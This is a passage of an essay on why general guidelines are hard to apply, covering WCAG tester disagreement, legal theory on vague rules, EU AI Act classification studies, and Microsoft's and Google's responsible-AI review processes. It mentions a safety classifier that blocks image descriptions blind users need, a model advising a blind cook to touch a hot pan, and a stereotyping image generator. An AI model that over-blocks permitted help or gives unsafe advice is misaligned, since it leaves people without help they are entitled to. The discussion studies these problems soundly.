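WCAG is detailed and stable, but trained testers often disagree about whether a page meets it, and most websites fail. *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* (Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper, 2012) reports a study in which 25 experienced evaluators checked four web pages against WCAG 2.0. A criterion counted as reliable if at least 80% of them agreed on it, but agreement almost never got that high. It averaged between 70% and 75%, and the error rate was about 29%. Novices with some training agreed with one another about as often, but their verdicts were less accurate. Pooling the findings of two experienced evaluators worked best, but it caught at most 76% of the real problems.

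The sample was only four pages, and the evaluators worked without consulting one another, whereas colleagues in a company can confer. In the study by Kim and colleagues, annotators judging whether AI answers about disability were harmful agreed about 73% of the time. The two figures come from different tasks and were calculated differently, so they don't show that the two kinds of judgement are equally hard. They do suggest that even a detailed success criterion, such as the one on text alternatives, requires judgements on which experts can often disagree.

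But ambiguity can't explain most of the failures on real websites. Ott reports in *This Still Not for Everyone* that 95.9% of the home pages in WebAIM's annual test had at least one detectable WCAG failure in 2026. The share had fallen from 97.8% in 2019 to 94.8% in 2025. Six kinds of error, including missing text alternatives and low contrast, make up about 96% of those detected, and they have been the same six since the study began. In 2025, WebAIM found low-contrast text on 79.1% of the pages, although a developer can check contrast in seconds.

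The headline rate is harsh because it counts a page with one pale caption the same as a page that a blind person can't use at all. The number of errors per page is a better measure of how bad the pages are. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* puts the average at 56.1 in 2026, up from 51 a year earlier. Pages also got bigger. WebAIM counted an average of 1,257 elements (pieces of page code, such as links and images) on each home page in 2025, and Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* gives 1,437 for 2026. Errors rose by about 10% and elements by about 14%, so developers may have made slightly fewer errors per element, although users still face more errors on each page.

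In WebAIM's 2025 data, home pages with .gov addresses averaged 19.6 accessibility errors, compared with 49.8 for .com. Part of the reason may be that accessibility law has bound US public bodies for longer and more directly than most private websites. But government pages may also have fewer advertisements and shopping tools, both of which were associated with more errors. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

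Moharana and colleagues cite earlier studies in which web professionals blamed poor compliance on confusing guidelines and on too little time, training and support from managers. They also report that Azenkot and colleagues found that educating others is a core part of accessibility specialists' work. A detailed standard gives these specialists specific requirements to teach, but product teams still need time to learn them, and managers still need a reason to delay a launch.

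### What WCAG leaves out of AI output

WCAG applies to a web page whether a person or an AI model wrote it. If a council uses a model to make a chart for its website, the chart needs readable colours and a text alternative, which someone has to add before publication if the model doesn't supply one. The Department of Justice worried that local governments were already publishing large amounts of inaccessible AI-generated material, and it cited a university's guidance that leading image generators don't supply text alternatives with their pictures.

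Chatbots are harder to check because their answers don't exist until a user asks a question. Before launch, a team can test the text box and buttons and check whether tables in a sample of answers have proper headings, but it can't inspect every answer. WCAG's ordinary criteria on contrast and structure still apply to answers that appear on a web page, so Moharana and colleagues go a little too far when they say that WCAG gives no guidance on making model output accessible. Their claim is fair about the larger problem, though, because W3C wrote those criteria for content that an author can check and correct. W3C intends WCAG 3 to also cover emerging technologies, but the draft is years from completion.

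WCAG also has no criterion for whether an answer is safe or a picture is fair. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a model suggested that a blind cook touch a hot pan. If that advice had appeared in clear black text with correct headings, the page would have passed. A research manager told Moharana and colleagues about an image generator that drew disabled people as an angry old man in a wheelchair. Under WCAG, that picture would need an accurate text alternative, which would convey the stereotype to blind users too.

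## Why a general guideline does not settle a particular project

A company that wants its image generator to stop drawing demeaning pictures of disabled people can't borrow a rule from WCAG, so it has to write its own. It might write that products should not demean people. Everyone at the company could agree with that and still disagree about whether a particular picture is demeaning.

Better drafting can help a guideline settle more cases, but general wording will always leave some undecided. More precise wording takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if similar cases keep coming up, and AI products are often too new or too different from one another for that.

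### Clear cases and doubtful ones

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a family car, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general language "open texture" and gave two reasons for it. People who write rules can't foresee every situation, so they haven't decided what they would want in the situations they missed. Whoever wrote the park rule wanted peace and quiet, but never had to decide whether to give up a little of it so that a child could have fun.

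A rule against demeaning people works the same way. The angry old man in a wheelchair that one company's image generator drew is a fairly clear case. A picture of a wheelchair racer above the word "inspiration" is less clear, because some people find such images patronising and others like them. The annotators in the DisaBench study had the same trouble with pity and glorification.

Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, answered an earlier version of Hart's argument in 1958. Fuller imagined veterans who wanted to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it would not disturb anyone's quiet. Fuller argued that people can't apply even the clearest word without asking what the rule is for. By this reasoning, a company can't settle a dispute about a guideline by defining its words if nobody remembers, or ever agreed on, why the company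 adopted it.

### When a precise rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of precise laws, which he calls "rules", and vague laws, which he calls "standards". Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts fill in the details of a standard afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards cost more each time someone has to work out how to behave or a court has to judge what they did. The names can be confusing because WCAG is commonly called a standard, although its success criteria are closer to Kaplow's rules.

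A company can do the same sums. Suppose that a general guideline takes five working days to write and three days of discussion to apply to each project. A precise requirement on the same subject takes 60 days to research and write, but a reviewer can check a project against it in half a day. These figures are invented. The number of projects at which the two cost the same is the extra cost of writing the requirement, divided by the saving on each project:

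(60 − 5) ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 22

The requirement is cheaper from the 23rd project on. But if the technology changes so much that the company has to rewrite the requirement after ten projects, the company never recovers the cost of the first version. Whether the requirement is worth writing therefore depends on how many similar cases arise before the next rewrite.

Precision also affects what people build. According to Kaplow, people are more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. A team that reads "users must be able to delete stored information" can plan a delete button in the first month, but if the guideline only says "respect users' expectations", the team may not learn what it should have built until the launch review.

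Some precise rules are easy to write and enforce, but they tend to be crude. A company could write a ban on all nudity in image descriptions in an afternoon, and software could enforce it more or less automatically, but the ban would also stop a museum's app from describing the Venus de Milo. It is harder to write a precise rule that gives sensible answers across many products.

A general guideline is hard to apply to individual AI products because they raise such different problems. A single numerical threshold for fairness, for example, could hardly suit all of them. Deng and colleagues found that health developers worry about how a model ranks patients for treatment, while lenders have to follow fair-lending law and limits on collecting demographic data. People who build recommender systems have to consider who gets seen, and how this changes as the system learns from its own results.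 Chatbots may use an inappropriate tone or manipulate users emotionally.

How long a rule has been in use also affects how easy it is to apply. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) contrasts two European laws that sort products into risk classes. The medical device regulation has detailed criteria and builds on decades of practice under an earlier directive. The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, covers a fast-changing technology and has few precedents, so its readers face more uncertainty.

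Some questions about AI recur, such as whether users can delete what a chatbot stores about them. If the argument from cost is right, companies should write precise requirements for these first and leave rarer questions to a general guideline.

### Do companies keep their rules vague on purpose?

A more cynical explanation is that vague rules suit the people who write them. A company with a vague rule can launch almost anything it likes and still claim to have followed its principles. Product teams may also benefit, because they know better than any reviewer how much a repair would cost, and a vague rule gives them more room to exaggerate that cost.

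Some evidence supports this view. Deng and colleagues describe studies in which organisations adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for publicity, or followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. They also cite research on American anti-discrimination law, which left employers unsure what it required. Many employers set up formal personnel procedures, and courts treated these as evidence of diligence even where the underlying practices had not changed. A later study found a similar pattern with privacy law. In both cases companies were responding to vague laws, so the research shows how firms can exploit vagueness, not why they would write vague rules themselves.

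Self-interest can't fully explain why guidelines are vague. European lawmakers had no AI products to launch, yet they wrote an AI Act whose key terms puzzle trained readers. The company that Moharana and colleagues studied had vague RAI guidelines but detailed accessibility guidelines, although its managers could have benefited from some freedom on accessibility too. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because WCAG and accessibility law gave the company a detailed model and a reason to follow it. Vague guidelines also have drawbacks for a company. Reviewers spend longer on each case, and a cautious reviewer can use a broad guideline to stop a product that would have been allowed under any list of banned features.

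The two explanations predict different behaviour once a company has answered the same question several times. If it then writes the answer into its rules, the early vagueness was probably due to inexperience. If it keeps deciding each case afresh, and the decisions keep favouring the launch, the cynical explanation looks more likely. Outsiders seldom see enough decisions from one company to tell which explanation is right.

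### What an interpreter has to decide

Whatever the reason for a vague guideline, the person who applies it to a project has to answer some or all of these questions:

- Does the rule cover this system at all?
- What does its key term mean here?
- What level is enough?
- What evidence counts?
- If two rules conflict, which one wins?
- Who decides?

The answers can determine both whether a product passes and whether the team needs an exception, which only senior leaders can approve at the company in the interview study. One dispute from that study shows how.

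### A filter that blocks image descriptions

A team wanted to launch a feature that lets blind people and people with low vision ask questions about an image. A safety classifier checked what went into the AI model and what came out, and blocked material the company considered inappropriate, such as pornography. A safety analyst who reviewed the project pointed out that the feature would refuse to describe some images that sighted users could see. The analyst thought the company should go against its responsible-AI policy in this case, because following it would make the product inaccessible. Moharana and colleagues do not report what the company decided, and they quote the analyst's account of the policy rather than the policy itself.

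The table shows how different answers to four of the questions would affect the result. The answers are possible readings, not the company's own.

| Question | Ordinary reading of the policy | Exception needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy cover this feature? | No, it covers sexual material that a model invents, not descriptions of existing pictures | Yes, it covers everything that goes into or comes out of the model |
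| What does "inappropriate" mean here? | Unsuitable for this user and purpose | Sexual, whatever the purpose |
| What level is enough? | A short, factual description is acceptable | No sexual description is acceptable, however short |
| Which rule wins? | A written company rule puts equal access first | No such rule exists, so someone has to set the policy aside |

The team needs an exception only if all four answers come from the right-hand column. A team in a hurry therefore has four chances to argue that it already complies, and some of those arguments may be good. The analyst seems to have rejected all four, since the analyst said the policy required the block and wanted the company to depart from it.

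The choice between the columns depends on why the company has the policy. If the company wants to spare people sexual material they didn't ask for, the block could defeat that purpose. A blind office worker who receives an unexplained picture might forward it to a colleague without knowing it is pornographic. A sentence such as "This is a sexually explicit photograph" would protect her better than an error message. But if the company wants its models never to write sexual text, perhaps because children use the same product, a detailed description is what the policy is meant to prevent, even if a sighted person could see the picture.

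The one-sentence warning would tell the office worker what she needs to know, but it would not give a blind adult the same access as a sighted adult who chose to look at the picture. If the company aims for equal access, someone has to decide how much detail that requires.

Testing could narrow the disagreement. The team could measure how often the classifier blocks harmless pictures, such as a photograph of a rash or of a mother breastfeeding. If most blocked images are harmless, the main fault is in the software, and engineers could fix it without a policy exception. The team could also check whether sighted people see the same images in the same product, and whether the model's descriptions stay factual when it describes sexual scenes. Someone must also decide how much testing is enough and whether blind users should take part.

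The conflict between equal access and the content policy is harder. If the company's accessibility guidelines clearly required a description of every image, leaving the block in place would itself need an exception from those guidelines. But the company wrote them for conventional apps and websites, and they may not mention a tool that describes other people's pictures. The analyst could then cite only a general expectation of equal access, which is a weaker argument against a written policy.

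A reviewer may be able to decide alone what a policy means, but can't grant an exception to it. The first person to describe a problem strongly influences who hears about it. The question can stay with the reviewers if that person asks "What does our policy mean for image descriptions?", but it goes to more senior staff if they ask "May we break our policy?" If the company wants every future image-description tool to handle adult pictures differently, it should revise the policy instead of granting the same exception repeatedly.

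### Sorting real systems under the EU AI Act

Researchers can rarely test how well people apply confidential company guidelines, so many of the available measurements use the EU AI Act. The Act is only a rough substitute, because it is a law with penalties, it is longer than most company guidelines, and its readers usually can't ask the people who wrote it what they meant. But as with company guidelines, readers have to decide which general category a particular system belongs to. The Act prohibits a few uses of AI and sets much stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems than for most others.

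The broadest test is *AI Act* (2023), a study by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business. The initiative's staff took 106 systems from a public library of examples and asked whether each counted as AI, whether the law covered it, whether the law prohibited it and, if not, whether it was high-risk. They judged 19 (18%) to be high-risk and 44 (42%) low-risk, thought one might be prohibited, and could not classify the other 42 (40%).

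The unclear cases clustered in certain areas. Nine of ten systems for human resources were high-risk, and 13 of 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven of ten for accounting and finance were unclear. This fits Hart's view that general words have many easy cases and a fringe of hard ones. One unclear term was "safety component". Software that predicts when a machine will need repair often isn't part of the machine, so the staff could not tell whether it counted as a component. They also could not tell whether it still counted if a backup system would prevent any harm when the software failed.

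The 40% probably overstates how unclear the final law is. The staff worked from drafts because lawmakers were still negotiating, and some descriptions of the systems were thin. According to notes to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, the exercise also left out a later provision that filters some systems out of the high-risk class. appliedAI had a stake in the result too, since it was lobbying for clearer rules on behalf of business. Still, it usefully observed that most of the unclear cases looked likely to be low-risk in its discussions with European institutions, whereas it expected companies in doubt to treat a system as high-risk to be safe.

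Schnitzer and colleagues tested the final text on employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. They built an online questionnaire that led users through the Act's categories. They first watched 11 people use it on their own projects, which ranged from a chatbot about cybersecurity to software for detecting fights in video from trains. Some users could not tell whether their product counted as an "AI system". Others might have applied the wrong definition of "safety component" without noticing, because the EU's rules on machinery define the same term differently. When asked whether a system was intended for a prohibited purpose, several people thought about how someone might misuse it, and often chose the wrong class as a result.

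Another 67 employees then used the questionnaire alone. Twenty-one had difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the one about whether some other European product law requires an outside body to assess the system, which depends on a list of 20 laws. Only about 9% clicked to see how to contact an expert, yet expert availability had the highest typical rating of any kind of help. Apparently most people didn't need an expert, but those who did valued the help a lot.

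These figures measure how hard people found the task, not whether they got it right. Someone who confidently misreads a term reports no difficulty. A company that relies on product teams to ask for help with unclear guidelines would miss these people.

### Whether trained readers agree

Two studies from late 2026 come closer to measuring agreement. In one, *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, five experts judged two open-source systems. All five called a hiring tool high-risk, but they split over a segmentation tool, whose class depended on the Act's rule about using biometric data to sort people into categories. Three called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell.

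Missing facts caused at least part of that split. Two of the experts commented that the documentation alone did not support the rule that decided the tool's class. The study tried to establish 44 facts about each system, but 38 remained unknown for one and 39 for the other. Two systems are far too few to estimate how often experts disagree, but the example suggests that a clearer rule would not have been enough, because a reader also needs to know what the software does and who will use it. A central review team can at least send a form back and ask for the missing information.

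*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) measured agreement about the text itself. Four people independently sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into categories. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement also used in the DisaBench study, ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 across pairs of readers and categories. They agreed most about duties to produce documents and least about which requirements pointed to risks specific to AI, where they needed more knowledge of the field. The four had similar professional backgrounds, so a lawyer and an engineer might agree less often. Agreement also doesn't show that their readings were correct.

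Both studies suggest that readers agree well on clear cases and concrete duties, and less well where they have to supply their own facts or expertise. The experienced evaluators who applied WCAG disagreed in a similar way, even though that standard is detailed. None of these studies had two reviewers independently judge the same product under the same internal company guideline, which would be the most direct test.

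### Whether a written code changes decisions

People may also read a general text and carry on as before. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional body whose code covers computing in general. The researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and the rest that it rested on the ACM code. The second group also saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, such as whether to copy work data to a personal drive to continue at home.

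The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In some situations, it could have made little difference because nearly everyone without it already gave the same answer. For example, 32 of the 34 students without the code refused to copy the data, as did 27 of the 29 who had it.

The experiment was also too small to rule out modest effects. In a situation about the responsibility to report something, 71% of the professionals with the code chose one option, compared with 59% of those without it. With about 50 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance, but it could also be real. Both groups had heard that the company took ethics seriously, so the comparison tests what a written code adds to that message. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical choices among people who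 had a code.

A company's RAI guideline differs from the ACM code because a reviewer may check whether the team followed it, so the experiment is weak evidence about central review. It does give a company reason to doubt that publishing a general text and asking staff to bear it in mind will change much. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) supports this doubt with interviews of 26 software practitioners in several countries. Most had some awareness of fairness, but they understood and applied it inconsistently from project to project, and often put adding missing features, meeting a deadline or making the model more effective ahead of it.

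One result of the experiment hints that a concrete example may work better than a general principle. One situation given to the students resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were more willing. This is only a hint, because students who follow such news may simply be more careful people.

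### Fitting a guideline to a product

The papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed often criticize guidance for being too abstract, but only 19 of the 161 proposed something designed for a particular application, industry or stage of development. Many existing tools help a team measure a finished model's output but offer little help with choosing data or instructing the people who label it, although labelling is a major source of bias.

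Tools can't make up for a team that doesn't understand the guideline. In one study in the review, participants tried to make a model fair by deleting the data on sex. But a model can often infer sex from other information, such as occupation, and without the data the team may be unable to check whether the model treats men and women differently. Participants in another study ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then picked measures to justify the model. Both groups could have told a reviewer that they had tested for fairness. Such mistakes are easier to make with generative AI, because a chatbot can produce endless different answers and it is often unclear which groups they affect.

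Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024), in *RAI Guidelines*, tried to make general guidelines easier to apply. They wrote 22 guidelines, each with an example, and put them on digital cards. A user picks a role and a stage of the project, then sees the relevant cards one at a time. For each card, the user says whether the team has already followed the guideline and, if not, whether it should in future. The tool uses the answers to sort the cards into three piles: done, to consider, and inapplicable.

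Fourteen researchers, engineers, designers and managers at a large technology company tried the cards and a Microsoft fairness checklist on their own projects. They gave the cards an average usability score of 66 out of 100 and the checklist 44. Twelve of the 14 found the guidelines valuable for learning about responsible AI. But the cards were an interactive tool built by the people running the study, while the checklist was a plain web page, so the gap may come as much from the design as from the guidelines. Participants still saw the checklist as useful for audits and certification.

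The sorting procedure relies on the user to interpret each guideline, and nobody checks the interpretation. This weakness matters more for launch decisions. A guideline is marked inapplicable whenever the user answers no to both questions, and someone who simply doesn't want to do the work would give the same answers. Some participants noticed the limits of working alone. One wanted guidelines tailored to the problems of the project, such as getting feedback from other people, and another said that some of the assessments needed an expert.

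People inside companies sometimes do this tailoring by hand. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023) describes a product manager at a technology company with more than 25,000 employees who annotated the company's fairness guidelines for colleagues. The manager added examples and questions about what each guideline meant for the sentiment analysis software the team was building, which judges whether text is positive or negative. A UX specialist in the same study wrote modules that turned guidelines into concrete examples. This work may not be part of anyone's job, and the next team may have to repeat it if nobody shares the result.

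Half of the 14 people who tried the cards said the examples were useful, and the employees who used the questionnaire by Schnitzer and colleagues looked up definitions and examples more than any other kind of help. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, open for comment until June 2026, also include a list of examples from various sectors.

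An example is easier to write than a precise rule and more informative than a general one, but someone must still judge whether a new product is similar enough. A ruling that a museum's app may describe a nude statue doesn't settle what a dating app may do with a user's photograph, but it gives the next reviewer a specific case to compare with. A central review team could collect such examples from its past decisions, provided it records its reasons.

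## How central review teams work

Most projects are ordinary, so Microsoft sorts them with software first so that its specialists can spend their time on the harder ones. When an unusual project reaches the reviewers, they look up past decisions. Microsoft has described this procedure in more detail than Google or Meta has described theirs, but it publishes much less about the results.

### Sorting projects by their answers

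A Microsoft team that wants to release a generative-AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or sound, first answers a few factual questions. Software uses the answers to assign a risk level and select the requirements that apply. Microsoft revised the rules for this sorting between mid-2025 and mid-2026, partly to help non-specialist employees understand their product's risks.

Microsoft doesn't publish the questions. They might cover whether the product remembers earlier conversations, can send an email without checking with the user, or will be used by children. A product manager can answer questions like these without reading the Responsible AI Standard. Asking whether the product is "high-risk" would be less reliable, since employees in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues struggled with such legal categories.

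The people who write the sorting rules still have to interpret the guidelines. They decide in advance that, say, a product with a memory needs extra tests, and the software applies that decision to every team that reports having one. This is quick and consistent, but the rules can only cover features their writers have thought of. A team may also answer wrongly, by mistake or because the true answer would add a month of work. Microsoft has introduced quality controls on the sorting, but it doesn't describe them or say how many products they moved to a different level. Specialists could check the sorting by assessing a random sample of the "low-risk" products from scratch.

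Other questions are meant to identify uses that the law forbids. Before the EU AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, Microsoft surveyed its engineering teams about products already on the market, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Experts read the answers and followed up on unclear ones. The company kept the questions in its central workflow tool for teams building new systems.

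Microsoft also has a list of "restricted uses", which its Office of Responsible AI updates from time to time. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary filing, describes these uses as subject to specific restrictions, so they are not necessarily banned. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, the rule is stricter, and a deployment for a restricted use "cannot proceed".

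### Review before release

Once a team has tested its product and added safeguards, it reviews the results with responsible-AI specialists, who can make recommendations or set further requirements. Champions and other colleagues often help the team prepare its documents beforehand.

The specialists depend heavily on evidence from the team they are reviewing. Microsoft's developers generally red-team their own products, attacking them to find faults. Products the company designates as high-risk go instead to its AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams. The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, while Microsoft now handles thousands of release reviews a year. One operation may cover several products, but most products probably reach the specialists without independent red teaming, which makes the review closer to an audit of the developers' work than to a separate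 investigation.

The developers of MAI-Image-1, an image generator that Microsoft launched in autumn 2025, found that a request for people jumping on a trampoline could produce pictures of children, even though the user hadn't mentioned any. They made the safety filter more sensitive, although it then also blocked some harmless pictures. Assessment teams reviewed the test results at every release checkpoint.

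### Three reasons for a closer look

Some projects need a sensitive-use review as well. The Office of Responsible AI runs these reviews for any project whose foreseeable use or misuse could:

- have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as software that decides who gets priority for healthcare might;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a safety alert system in a factory might if it failed;
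- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds might restrict the right to assemble.

The word "misuse" makes these criteria broad, because a team has to imagine what other people might do with its product. That is harder than reporting whether the product has a memory. Microsoft's examples include "court case prioritization" and tools that could produce disinformation without safeguards.

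Someone also has to interpret the criteria. Copilot Cowork, for example, is an agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps) that can send emails and arrange meetings from a user's work account. Microsoft reports that the product qualified for a sensitive-use review because of its agentic capabilities, but none of the three criteria mentions agents. Reviewers may have thought that an agent with access to someone's email could cause one of the listed harms, or the Standard may contain a trigger that Microsoft hasn't published. The answer affects many reviews, because more than 30% of recent sensitive-use cases involved agents or similar software.

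A sensitive-use review often ends with requirements that go beyond those for other products. For Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary of important findings in a radiologist's report, the main worry was that a draft might not match what the radiologist had found. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team set the feature to stay off until a radiologist asks for a draft, and blocked drafts from being added to a patient's record without the radiologist's approval.

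More than 100 radiologists then tried the tool on 40,000 reports in a private trial. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with minor edits or none. This suggests they found the drafts useful, but acceptance is a poor measure of accuracy. The safeguard depends on radiologists noticing mistakes, and a tired radiologist may miss one and approve the draft.

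### How an old case guides a new one

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated training lesson, explains how reviewers use earlier decisions. An employee who spots a possible sensitive use reports it through a central tool. A responsible-AI champion gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and checks whether a past case provides guidance. If it doesn't, or if the case needs more expertise, the champion takes it to a working group of experts. The most novel and serious cases can go to Microsoft's senior leaders. The lesson describes an older set of committees, and more recent reports refer instead to a Sensitive Uses Panel, so the names and routes have probably changed.

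In the lesson's main example, a law enforcement agency asked for a facial recognition system to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three uses, and the working group decided each one separately.

The group would not support using the technology in traffic stops. It called this use "premature" because it thought the technology was too immature to prevent its mistakes from causing serious harm. The lesson adds that identifying people in uncontrolled surroundings can lead to wrongful arrests, and that studies have found more errors for women and minorities. Microsoft agreed to build a trial version for the two prison uses if people kept control of it. The customer also had to train its staff, exchange feedback with Microsoft, and return to Microsoft before using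 the system for anything else.

Suppose a football club asks for a system to spot banned fans at its gates. As in the prison case, the cameras would be in fixed places and the club would have a list of people to look for. But most people in the queue would not be on the list, and a false match could get an innocent fan detained. In that respect, the request is closer to the traffic stop case. Reviewers can use the reasons for the earlier decisions to work out what to ask about the lighting, the error rates and what a steward does when the system reports a match.

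Precedents also go out of date. More accurate facial recognition would weaken the argument that it is too early to use it in traffic stops, but it wouldn't answer someone who objects to the police scanning drivers' faces at all. Reviewers therefore need to know which of the original reasons depended on the technology of the time, and they need a way to reopen old decisions. If champions can settle routine cases from past guidance, a mistake in an early case could spread to later ones without any expert reviewing it again.

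### Guidance where no policy exists

Past cases are less helpful when nobody at the company has built anything similar. In 2025 Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI launched its Emerging Technologies programme to study new capabilities, such as agents that operate a computer, before the company has a formal policy on them. The programme gives product teams early guidance based on the company's AI principles. The sensitive-use team had already drafted guidance on audio, image editing and agents in 2024.

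The same team had worked on Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's chatbot, before its release in October 2024. Reviewers arranged for internal and external red teams to attack the product, and helped the developers design tests for risks specific to sound. One worry was that the chatbot might imitate a real person's voice, so the developers added a check that blocks any speech that differs too much from the voices on offer. The team looks for patterns across its cases when it drafts early guidance, so it can advise other teams on a problem like this long before the problem leads to a formal requirement.

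Microsoft doesn't explain how binding the early guidance is. It is only advice if teams can ignore it without asking anyone, but if reviewers won't approve a release that doesn't follow it, it works much like a requirement, even though it hasn't gone through the company's usual consultation on new policies.

### The weekly load

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft received nearly 2,500 generative-AI cases, or about 48 a week, and more than 450 sensitive-use cases, or about nine a week.

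| | 2024 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Weekly average, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative-AI cases | More than 1,300 | Nearly 2,500 | About 48 |
| Sensitive-use cases | 396 | More than 450 | About 9 |

Adding the two rows together would probably count some projects twice, because 77% of sensitive-use cases in 2024 involved generative AI. A single product can also account for several cases. Many of the 2024 cases came from teams replacing the model in an existing application or adding languages to it, and Microsoft 365 Copilot went through review before every release cycle.

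Generative-AI cases nearly doubled between the two periods, while sensitive-use cases rose by about 14%. Microsoft may have released more AI features, but simpler forms could also have encouraged teams to submit more. The sensitive-use team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, almost a quarter of them in the latest 12 months.

Microsoft doesn't publish the number of reviewers, so outsiders can't calculate how long each case gets. In April 2025 its responsible-AI community had more than 540 people, over half of them full-time, but they included researchers and engineers with other work to do. If 20 people only reviewed generative-AI cases, they could spend about two working days on each. That might be plenty for a chatbot that has added Portuguese, but it might not be enough for an agent that can spend a company's money.

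Sensitive-use cases are likely to take longer to review. Nearly 30% of the latest ones were custom systems, which require reviewers to understand the customer's plans as well as the software. About a fifth of those custom systems, or fewer than 30 cases, were in healthcare and life sciences. In the facial recognition case, the important facts were about traffic stops and prisons, and Microsoft's engineers could not have learned them from their code.

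### How often reviewers say no

Microsoft counts the cases that teams submit, but the chapters on releasing and using AI in its 2026 report do not say how many projects reviewers refused or changed, or how many went ahead under an exception. The training lesson does mention that Microsoft sometimes advised teams to drop projects it couldn't deliver in line with its principles.

The number of submissions is a poor measure of how strict the reviewers are, because the published total of 450 sensitive-use cases would be the same whether they had refused five or 150. Microsoft said in its 2025 filing that it didn't regard a growing number of cases as a sign of success and that the number might eventually level off or fall.

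A count of refusals would be useful only with clear definitions. In the facial recognition example, the working group turned down one use and allowed two with conditions. Microsoft then explained its objections to the customer, who decided not to pursue the use in traffic stops. The company could record this as a refusal, a withdrawal or an approval with changes. Some teams may also abandon an idea before they submit it because they expect reviewers to reject it. A low refusal rate would therefore be as hard to interpret as a low number of exceptions.

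Microsoft has published a breakdown by type of the AI security and safety cases that people reported in 2025, with 28.0% classed as "not a vulnerability" and 7.4% as "not a safety harm". It could publish a similar breakdown for sensitive uses, counting the projects that reviewers approved unchanged, approved with conditions or refused, along with withdrawals and exceptions. These totals wouldn't reveal trade secrets. Without them, Microsoft's figures are good evidence that it does a lot of reviewing, but very weak evidence of how often a review changes a launch.

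### Google's separate reviews for models and products

Google divides the work between several groups. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, that approves model releases. Applications built on those models go through the company's launch systems and central risk reviews by experts, and Google also has forums for various kinds of application.

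This arrangement saves effort because Google can test a model once and then use it in many products. But some risks only appear in the finished product. For example, the Gemini agent in the Chrome browser can fill a shopping basket, which a model that only answers questions can't do. Google gave this agent a second model that vetoes actions the user didn't intend, and the user has to confirm payments. Application reviewers need to know which risks the model's reviewers left for them, but Google doesn't explain how it tells them.

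The AGI Futures Council makes recommendations about the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Google says the council complements the launch forums, so the council probably doesn't decide whether individual products may launch.

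Google used to rely more visibly on one central team, which reviewed new AI before launch and consulted experts on subjects such as privacy and human rights, according to its undated page *AI Governance reviews and operations*. The team also asked groups of employees from different backgrounds about cultural questions. This work belonged to the Responsible Innovation team, which Google moved into its compliance office in 2022 to make governance more centralised, according to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

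Google's Responsible Innovation team did more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which reproduces WIRED's reporting. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that the team then lost its leader and that Google moved 90% of its members to the trust and safety team. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

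Google's 2026 account gives some of those details but not the number of launches the new forums review, so outsiders can't tell whether Google now reviews more projects than the old team did, or reviews them more thoroughly. The old team's ten reviews a week were close to Microsoft's nine sensitive-use cases and far below its 48 generative-AI cases, but the comparison isn't much help because the companies may count quite different things as a review.

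Google publishes more about its most important models. When it released Gemini 3, it published a report on how it had tested the model for severe risks and why it considered the model safe to deploy. Outside readers can check that reasoning, but they can't see the Launch Review forum's discussions. Google hasn't promised anything similar for every application.

### Meta's automated reviews

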